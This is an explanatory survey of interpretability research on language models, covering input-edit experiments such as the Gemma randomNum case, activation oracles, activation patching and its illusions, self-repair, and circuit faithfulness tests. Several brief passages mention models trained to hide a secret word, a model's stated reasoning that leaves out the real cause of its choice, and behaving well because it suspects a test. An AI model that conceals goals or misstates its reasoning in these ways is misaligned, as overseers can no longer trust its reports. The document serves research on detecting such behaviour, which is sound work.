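An explanation method does well if the answer changes after few replacements. To check that the edited texts were natural, the researchers measured how improbable 200 original sentences were under the model and set the limit at the 99th percentile. For an off-the-shelf version of Google's Gemma-2B, 93 to 100% of film-review sentences with mask or "unknown" tokens exceeded the limit, compared with 1 to 11% of those rewritten by an editor. For a version fine-tuned on the task, hardly any sentences exceeded it with any kind of edit. Whether an edit makes a sentence unnatural therefore depends on the model being tested.

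To change the fine-tuned model's answer on film reviews, one of the editors had to replace an average of about 33% of the words when they were chosen by simple gradient scores, 45% when chosen at random, and 46% when chosen by integrated gradients. These averages count texts whose answer never changed as 50%. On news articles with the off-the-shelf model, no method consistently beat random choices.

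A natural edit is ambiguous too, because it adds text as well as removing it. If the editor turns "it is very funny" into "it is not funny", the answer changes because of "not", even if "very" contributed almost nothing. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model. One good edit is therefore rarely enough, and researchers need others to separate the possible causes.

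### Why Gemma misread a function

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, give an example that needs no attribution method. A user asked the language model Gemma-3-27B to explain a 50-line animation script. One function in the script, randomNum, takes two parameters, max and min. It multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first two operations give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma said the result lay between 2 and 9.

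The researchers collected 30 responses to the same prompt, and 26 misstated the range. They then renamed the parameters a and b throughout the script and changed nothing else. After this change, only 1 of 30 responses was wrong. If the names made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a billion experiments.

Renaming doesn't change what the function does, so a model that worked out the range from the arithmetic alone would give the same answer both times. Both versions are also ordinary code, so unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain the different answers. This shows an unexpected computation, in which Gemma's answer depends on names that should be irrelevant. The experiment used no explanation method that could have misdescribed this computation, although the count relies on another language model to recognise wrong answers.

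It remains to find out what it is about the names that matters, and whether anything else contributes. The researchers tried these further edits:

| Edit | Wrong responses | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Both names changed to a and b | 3% | Whether the names matter |
| Only max changed, to a | 17% | Whether "min" is enough |
| Only min changed, to offset | 7% | Whether "max" is enough |
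| Names changed to multiplier and offset | 10% | Whether any meaningful names mislead |
| Names changed to upper and lower | 57% | Whether only the exact words mislead |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% | Whether the surrounding code misleads |
| Comment added on what each parameter does | 73% | Whether Gemma lacks this information |
| Gemma asked to find bugs | 43% | Whether Gemma avoids criticising the code |

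The error remains when the surrounding script is removed, so not every edit eliminates it. Changing either name alone nearly eliminates it, but replacing both with other names that suggest limits leaves it in more than half of the responses. This supports the researchers' conclusion that Gemma relies on a pair of names that suggest a range.

The effect of changing one name depends on whether the other is changed too, much like the wings and the leaf in the earlier example. Changing max alone lowers the error rate by 70 points and changing min alone lowers it by 80, but changing both lowers it by only about 83. No division of the credit between the names would predict all three results, but editing the names shows the pattern directly.

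The evidence rules out some alternatives less firmly than others. The investigation classed reluctance to point out bugs as refuted because the error was still common when Gemma was asked to look for them. But asking halved the error rate, so reluctance or a less careful reading may contribute. With 30 responses per version, the comment's effect of about 14 points could be due to chance. The reported edits also do not show whether the unusual parameter order, max before min, plays a part. Swapping the two in the function and every call would test this.

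### Turning edits into a benchmark

The randomNum case is one of thousands produced by CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated procedure that Karvonen and colleagues ran mainly on real conversations between users and chatbots. For the evaluation data, it works as follows:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
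3. An agent based on the same model edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers each time and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only cases with high scores.

The researchers use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, because many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each case they draw up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard anything in between because samples this small are noisy. When a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two sets of 30 answers typically varies by about 13 points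 even if the edit does nothing. The false claims are plausible too, because they come from edits that the agent chose to test. Further filters remove vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that a second agent couldn't reproduce, leaving 1,294 claims about Gemma.

Editing the input can also show that an explanation is false. Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first in the list, and mentioned in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Fame may have played some part, but the stated reason left out the show's position in the list, which mattered most.

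### Tools that put activations into words

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations. One was the sparse autoencoder, and the other two produce sentences.

To question an activation oracle about another model's activations, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt with placeholders, such as "? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", and add one activation vector *v* from the model under study to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder:

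new activation = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as *h*. The oracle trains on about a million examples, in which it answers questions about a model's instructions, classifies texts, and predicts the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. When tested on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals.

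*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces an autoencoder made of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and the finished autoencoders explained 60 to 80% of the variance. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and some contain false details, such as the name of a king who isn't mentioned in the text. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other means. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the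 researchers changed this to "champagne", so that word alone was not the cause. They eventually found faulty training data that paired English translations of prompts with untranslated replies.

### No improvement over reading the transcript

In the test by Karvonen and colleagues, a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of the tools up to five times. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. For the claims about Gemma, the results were:

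| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for claims about Qwen3-8B, with more or fewer tool calls, and after another model had optimised the instructions for each tool overnight.

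The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus answered more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video platform, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma entered "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

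The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour but almost never explicitly linked them. A judge model found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

This helps explain why similar tools do better on planted behaviours, where narrow fine-tuning often leaves readable traces. A model trained to hide the word "moon" may have moon-related activations while it discusses something else, so an investigator can find the secret by looking for a concept that is absent from the conversation. In the randomNum case, the cause is already visible in the code. A tool that reports "maximum" and "minimum" repeats names the predictor can read there, and the predictor still has to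 work out whether those names caused the error. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. Such an oracle would do well on many tests but add nothing for a predictor that already has the text.

Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack the causal information or the tools fail to extract it. They also limit the result to tools that don't intervene, since the predictors could neither edit the prompt nor change activations. Editing the prompt would have let the predictors run the experiment whose outcome they had to predict, and changing activations would have let them approximate it. The highest possible score is also unknown, because some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the edit.

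The benchmark also covers only behaviours that a clean edit to the input can explain, and nobody needs a tool for those. Tools would be most valuable where no such edit exists, such as when finding out whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected a test. The result is a bad sign for tools in such cases, but it isn't conclusive.

Defenders of these tools often say their main use is to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, at least 60% of attempts included the autoencoder's suggested cause among the first three guesses. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier.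 A tool could also draw attention to behaviour that nobody had thought to ask about.

### What an input edit leaves open

The edits show that the names max and min cause Gemma's error, but not how they do so inside the network. According to the investigation's written explanation, the names override Gemma's mathematical reasoning, since Gemma usually describes each step of the calculation correctly before giving the wrong range. But Gemma may instead never combine the steps into a range, and just recall that functions with these parameter names usually return values between the two. Either process could produce every error rate in the table.

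More edits might separate these two possibilities if they predict different answers for some other function. But two mechanisms can also give the same answer for every input. For example, the table of sums and the general rule for adding on a clock face always agree, so editing the numbers can't distinguish them. Testing a claim about which internal process produced an answer requires changing something inside the network.

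## Checking an explanation by replacing internal activations

To find out where in the network the parameter names mislead Gemma, a researcher could run it on the version of the animation script that uses a and b, save one layer's activations, and insert them into a run on the version that uses max and min. If Gemma then gave the correct range, that layer would carry information that determines which of the two answers Gemma gives. This procedure, called activation patching, tests a claim about a model's internals more directly than editing the input does, but a patch can also produce the expected answer by a route that the model never normally uses.

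### Copying an activation from one run to another

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the procedure with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, which it completes with "Paris".
2. Save the activation of one component, such as a layer.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but replace that component's activation with the saved one.

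If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

A layer's activation usually carries many kinds of information, so researchers often want to copy only one of them. If a feature has its own direction in the space of activations, as work on sparse autoencoders assumes, they can patch along that direction alone. Let *a* be the activation from the Eiffel Tower run, *b* the one from the Colosseum run, and *v* a direction of length 1. Patching along *v* gives:

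patched activation = *b* + (*v*·*a* − *v*·*b*) *v*

Here *v*·*a* measures how far *a* extends along *v*. If *a* = (3, 1), *b* = (1, 5) and *v* = (1, 0), the patched activation is (3, 5). The first coordinate comes from the Eiffel Tower run, and the second, which is perpendicular to *v*, stays as it was in *b*.

Because the right direction is not known in advance, distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from pairs of prompts. The researcher first states what the output should be if the patch swaps the feature in question. DAS then patches along a trial direction and adjusts that direction, but not the model's weights, until the outputs match these predictions as closely as possible. It can find features spread over many neurons. Its developers used it on a small network that compares pairs of objects, and found that the network followed a simple symbolic procedure that was not visible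 in any individual neuron.

### How a patch can open an unused route

Suppose a layer has two activations. They are (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower prompt and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum prompt, and the rest of the network reads only the second one. The output is therefore 0 for both prompts, and this layer has no influence on the answer. A researcher now copies different parts of the first activation into the Colosseum run:

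| Part copied | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

In the last row, the two activations have components 1/√2 and −1/√2 along the direction. The difference is √2, so patching adds √2 times (1, 1)/√2, or (1, 1), to (−1, 0) and gives (0, 1). The first coordinate is disconnected, meaning that it differs between the prompts but the network doesn't use it. The second is dormant, meaning that the network uses it but it never varies. Patching along the diagonal uses the variation in the first coordinate to change the second. DAS searches for directions that change the output, so it would choose this one, and the researcher might conclude that the network gets the identity of the landmark in the prompt from this layer.

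Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In one of their prompts, Mary and John go to the store, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads (the units of an attention layer that move information between words) signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. A feed-forward layer between the two groups of heads seemed to contribute little. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for name order in that layer, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

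Success was measured by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Each patch came from a prompt with the names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the wrong name score higher. A 0% decrease in the logit difference means no change, 100% means a tie, and more than 100% means the wrong name now scores higher. A negative value means the right name's lead has grown.

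| Part copied | Feed-forward layer: decrease | Feed-forward layer: answers flipped | Residual stream: decrease | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

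In the feed-forward layer, most of the learned direction's effect depends on a component that cannot affect the output by itself. The layer converts 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions do not change the output. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so finding one is not evidence that the layer had learned anything about names.

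Makelov and colleagues give the direction in the residual stream as an example of a success. It keeps most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, which in this test is the part that three of the name-copying heads do not read. It is also close to the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78). Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream because every earlier component has to act through it, whereas information can bypass a single feed-forward layer.

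### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that such directions are illusions. One of their arguments uses a three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues built as an illustration. For an input *x*, the network's activations are (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second activation plus the third, which equals *x*. Both sides agree that the third activation carries the input. Copying it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues then apply the test from the table above, removing the part of this direction that the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and patching with the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). The output reaches only 1.8, so the test would reject a direction that both sides accept.

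This result depends on the length of the remainder, which is less than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula assumes, the output reaches 5 again. It also reaches 5 when we do the same for (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory in this network. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the accepted one keeps 20%. The test therefore fails to separate the two directions here, with or without rescaling. It works in the two-coordinate example because the only coordinate the output depends on there never varies.

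Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that there is no reason to expect all the variation in activations across inputs to lie in directions that affect later layers. A useful direction may therefore have a large disconnected part, which they consider an ordinary fact about network geometry.

They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The patch in the feed-forward layer flipped only 4.2% of answers. They would call this a failure to find anything, because their own studies often reach far higher rates (about 85% in one case). They add that the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half, but the answer stays the same. GPT-2 usually gives the right name a much higher probability than this. Its average logit difference of about 3.5 means odds of 33 to 1 in favor of the right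 name, and a 46.7% fall in that difference would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues consider this a large effect for a single component, because three such components together could flip the answer.

The reply is most convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL give the wrong city for a landmark. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may have learned only to produce that one answer. The experiment on names does not have this problem, because its test sentences used new names, objects and wording.

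The two sides agree about the feed-forward layer more than their exchange suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also flipped about 4% of answers by intervening in that layer and 70% by intervening in the residual stream, and they concluded that the feed-forward activations carry hardly any information about name order. The two sides disagree mainly about what makes an explanation faithful. Wu and colleagues consider an explanation faithful if it correctly predicts how the model behaves under researchers' interventions. Makelov and colleagues also require it to describe how the model computes its answer without intervention, though they admit that they cannot define the true explanation exactly. They allow that the feed-forward layer might contain two real signals that cancel out, but think this is unlikely to happen in layer after layer.

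In the two-coordinate example, the claim that moving the activation along the diagonal changes the output is true, so it is faithful in the first sense. But the claim that the network uses this layer to tell the landmarks apart is false, because the output is always 0 in ordinary runs. Explaining why a model gave a surprising answer requires the second sense, because the question is about an ordinary run, though the first may be enough for controlling the model.

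### How often learned patches take the wrong route

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) measures how readily DAS exploits such routes by adding hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways stay inactive on every test prompt but respond when a patch pushes later activations outside their usual range. When a patch succeeds, Liu and Chen switch the pathways off and check whether it still works. In a task where the model continues a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", 81 to 100% of DAS's successes ran mainly through the added pathways, as long as those pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range. This shows that DAS readily uses such a route if a strong one exists, but not that ordinary models contain one.

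For unmodified models, Liu and Chen repeat each successful patch while keeping every later feed-forward unit within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the answer depended on abnormal activity, much of the effect should disappear. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, much of the effect disappeared for at most 0.8% of successful patches. In Qwen2.5-7B, it did so for about 30% of successful patches on a grammar task, but only with a version of DAS that could not use the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

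These low rates are only partly reassuring, because the check can miss a pathway in which each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. When tested on planted pathways of this kind in the three larger models, the check scored between 0.39 and 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing, at telling replacements that succeeded through the wrong pathway from genuine successes.

Measuring how unusual a patched activation looks is not a reliable way to tell whether the patch succeeded by the wrong route. Two common distance measures scored only 0.21 to 0.46 on the "he" or "she" task, which means that wrong-route successes tended to look more natural than genuine ones. This happened even though, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out, a change along a dormant direction is unnatural by definition, since ordinary inputs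 never produce it.

### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

In both of the GPT-2 experiments on name order, the learned direction changed the output more than copying the entire activation did. This is odd if the number measures what the network does at that point, since the whole includes the part. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain it with an approximation that holds for small changes. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and *w* the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Then:

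effect of copying everything ≈ *w*·Δ

effect of copying along *d* ≈ (*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ)

If we split the space into perpendicular directions, the effects of copying along each one add up to the effect of copying everything. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction. In the two-coordinate example, Δ is (2, 0) and *w* is (0, 1). Copying along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by 1, and copying along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 changes it by −1. These changes sum to 0, the effect of copying everything.

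The possible excess depends on the angle θ between the average change in the activation and the direction that the output reads. At the last activation before the output, in tasks with two possible answers:

largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole ≈ ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

In their models, the median angle between the change in the activation and the direction the output depends on was 79.7°. At that angle, replacing the activation along a single direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of replacing the whole activation. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between the two, like the diagonal in the example.

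Whether DAS finds such a direction depends on its training objective. The usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer even after the effect exceeds that of copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared it with a squared error, which penalises any distance from a target effect. They tested both on the last activation before the output in fourteen models. Copying this whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. With cross-entropy, DAS reached a median of 1.64 to 3.00 times this effect, depending on the model. With the squared error, the same starting directions and this effect as the target, it ended a median of 3% away from the target.

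In six smaller models, they also patched many locations inside the network. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained with squared error to match the effect of the whole activation at each location. It did not disappear when they trained to match the effect of replacing the whole prompt, which is more than a single location normally contributes. The measured effect thus follows the training target, so its size alone is little evidence about the network.

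DAS still outperformed replacing the whole activation in all 84 combinations of model and task after Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the prompt pairs so that only the noun's number changed. In some grammar tasks, the original pairs had also differed in the noun itself. That difference might have explained the advantage of DAS, because the whole activation could carry information that works against the desired answer, which a good direction would leave out.

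### Using the whole activation as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend three steps for reporting a learned effect:

1. Copy the whole activation at the same location and measure the effect, with a margin of error. Inside the network, also measure what the location adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger figure.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the training objective chose.
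3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

A further test repeats the learned patch with all later attention fixed at its values from the unpatched run. If the effect disappears, the patch worked by changing where later heads attend. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", patched with activations from a negative version of the review. An effect of 1 means the patch had the same effect as replacing the whole prompt.

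| Location | Learned direction | Whole activation (reference) | Ratio | Learned direction with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Last activation before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | | 0.01 |

The reference effect is larger for "sweet" at layer 8 than for "cherished" at layer 10, but the learned effects have the opposite order. At "cherished", nearly all of the learned effect comes from later heads attending to the word more than they normally would. At "I", which is the same in both versions of the review, the learned direction has a small effect although the whole activation has practically none. The researchers found 4,300 such locations, mostly with small effects. This count is compatible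 with Liu and Chen's low rates for GPT-2 and Pythia, because Liu and Chen counted only patches that both flipped the answer and relied on units outside their normal range.

The check would flag the feed-forward direction in GPT-2, where the reference is −8%. But exceeding the reference does not prove that a direction is wrong, since the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also exceeds its reference (140.7% against 123.6%). The check would also miss the illusory direction in the three-unit network, because that direction has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole activation. The check measures how much of an effect the network itself produces at a location, but not whether the network uses the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that the check does not settle whether the remaining effect is an illusion.

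The reference can also be too low because it measures the net change in the output. Replacing a component may change the output little even if that component contributes a lot in an ordinary run.

### When removing an important part changes little

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this in a language model with 7 billion weights that completed factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the answer's score if everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when researchers replace the layer's output with its output for an unrelated prompt and let later layers respond. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because damage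 to one layer should also harm the layers that depend on it.

When the researchers disabled attention layer 18 for one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the correct answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that others had suggested as the cause of such backups.

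Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads on ordinary text. They define:

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair has been observed in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model even did better without the head.

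Some self-repair happens without a backup component. Before producing its output, a language model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and every other contribution grows. Suppose the answer's score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the smaller divisor enlarges everything that remains by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair.

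Self-repair can hide both important components and their backups from a search that removes one part at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, where earlier work had identified eight backup heads. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone from the intact model separated the backups from other heads little better than chance (0.60, where 0.5 is guessing). When the researchers first removed the three main name-copying heads and then ranked the other heads by how much their importance grew, the score rose to 0.94.

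### Backups and counterweights

The word "backup" suggests a component that waits until another one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are active all along. In their account, these components are counterweights, which push against another component in every run, so removing that component also removes the reason for the opposing push. An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A component adds 1.0 to the answer's score, and a second component either opposes it with 70% of its strength or stays silent until it is gone and then supplies 0.7:

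| Second component | Score in an ordinary run | Score after removing the first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Backup | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Removing the first component changes the score by −0.3 in both cases. This correctly describes the component's net contribution to the ordinary run if there is a counterweight, but is misleading if there is a backup, because the ordinary answer then depended entirely on the first component. Weakening that component by half can distinguish the cases, since the score would fall by 0.15 with the counterweight but by 0.5 with a backup that responds only to complete removal.

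Ahmad and colleagues used this kind of graded test on four language models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the verdict. The researchers set this signal to its normal strength, zero and its reverse, and measured how later components responded. For 68 of the 81 components examined, the response fitted a straight line with a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines also predicted the responses at half strength fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads tested on the task with Mary and John followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

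This is good evidence that many apparent backups are counterweights. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' further claim that self-repair has a single explanation, because some components did not fit and they studied only two tasks. It also does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's irregular results, because the lines describe averages over many prompts, which can be regular even when the results for individual words are not.

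Components also oppose each other when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one just added. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, compared with about 0 for unrelated outputs. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, where researchers first described backup heads, so it cannot cause all self-repair.

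If removing a component has little effect, a researcher should measure its direct effect before calling it unimportant. If the direct effect is large, weakening the component in steps can show whether other components always counteract it or respond only to its loss. Removing it together with the components that respond shows how much the answer depends on the group. A complete explanation of the answer would have to include the components that always counteract it, because they affect the score in every run. It could leave out a backup that becomes active only when another component fails, but anyone who wanted to remove the behaviour from the model would have to deal with the backup too.

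## Whether a circuit that matches the model is the right explanation

Measuring one component at a time is not enough to explain a whole behaviour, such as choosing "Mary" after "John gave a bottle of milk to". Researchers usually propose a circuit, the part of the network that they think produces the behaviour, then disable the rest and check whether the circuit still gives the model's answers. A poor match counts against the proposed circuit, but a good match is harder to interpret, because a circuit can reproduce a model's successes without its mistakes, and circuits that contradict each other can match the model equally well.

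### How researchers find and score a circuit

Researchers first draw the model as a graph. In a transformer, the nodes are usually attention heads and feed-forward layers, and an edge joins two nodes if one uses the other's output. In this graph, GPT-2 small has 144 heads and about 32,500 edges. A circuit is a selection of nodes or edges that connects the input to the output. For the task with Mary and John, researchers originally chose 26 heads by hand. Automated methods now do much of this work. ACDC tries removing each edge in turn and leaves it out if the output hardly changes. EAP-IG estimates the effects of all the edges from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns an on-off switch for each edge.

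The nodes in a circuit still need inputs in place of those from the disabled parts. Zero ablation supplies zeros, and mean ablation supplies average activations from similar prompts. Resampling supplies the activations from one other prompt, such as a sentence with three different names, in which no name is repeated. Researchers then compare the circuit's logit difference, here called its margin, with the model's:

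faithfulness score = (circuit's average margin − average margin with everything disabled) / (model's average margin − average margin with everything disabled)

If the margins are 3.3 for the circuit, 3.5 for the model and 0.5 with everything disabled, the score is 2.8/3.0, or 0.93. A score above 1 means that the circuit's margin for the right name is larger than the model's.

The score depends on how researchers run the circuit. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) gave the 26-head circuit a score of 0.96 with mean ablation but 0.64 with resampling. Researchers also choose whether to keep only the selected edges or every edge that leaves a selected node. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping the extra edges can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

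### Statistical tests for circuits

A score of 0.96 sounds high, but it doesn't show whether the circuit contains everything that matters or only what matters. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these expectations into three strict tests:

1. Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit should outperform the model about as often as the model outperforms the circuit. They allowed a probability between 40% and 60%.
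2. Independence: once the circuit is disabled, the performance of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the model's.
3. Minimality: every edge should matter. To see how much an irrelevant edge changes the result, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and then removed one of the added edges. An original edge is unnecessary if its removal has no more effect than that.

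Two circuits that Tracr compiled from known programs passed all three tests. A small transformer's circuit for repeating earlier text failed only the equivalence test. A circuit for completing the documentation of a Python function passed only the minimality test. The GPT-2 circuit for the name task failed all three, as did one for completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the name circuit and 50% from the year circuit without making them much less faithful.

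These two circuits are still far from arbitrary. In a more lenient test, both were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model. Passing the strict tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes the first two when the test detects no difference or no relationship, and it can pass even if one exists. This is more likely with few or noisy data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference or relationship.

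If disabling a circuit harms performance on a task, that is only weak evidence that the circuit is specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that disabling one task's circuit of heads and layers harmed performance on an unrelated task about as much as disabling the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but only a small part of each example's circuit consisted of neurons that recurred across examples of the same task.

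### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

In a test of the name task by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in only 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts without reproducing any of its mistakes. So the researchers measured agreement separately on the prompts the model got right and the prompts it got wrong, where the circuit had to give the same wrong answer to count as agreeing.

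With mean ablation, the four circuits they tested agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of its correct answers but only 11.4 to 41.7% of its errors. Because there are only two names to choose from, tossing a coin would have reproduced about half of the errors. The table adds the results with resampling:

| Circuit | Faithfulness score (mean ablation) | Errors reproduced (mean ablation) | Errors reproduced (resampling) | Correct answers reproduced (resampling) |
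|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 0.96 | 15.2% | 40.6% | 91.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 11.8% | 24.8% | 91.5% |
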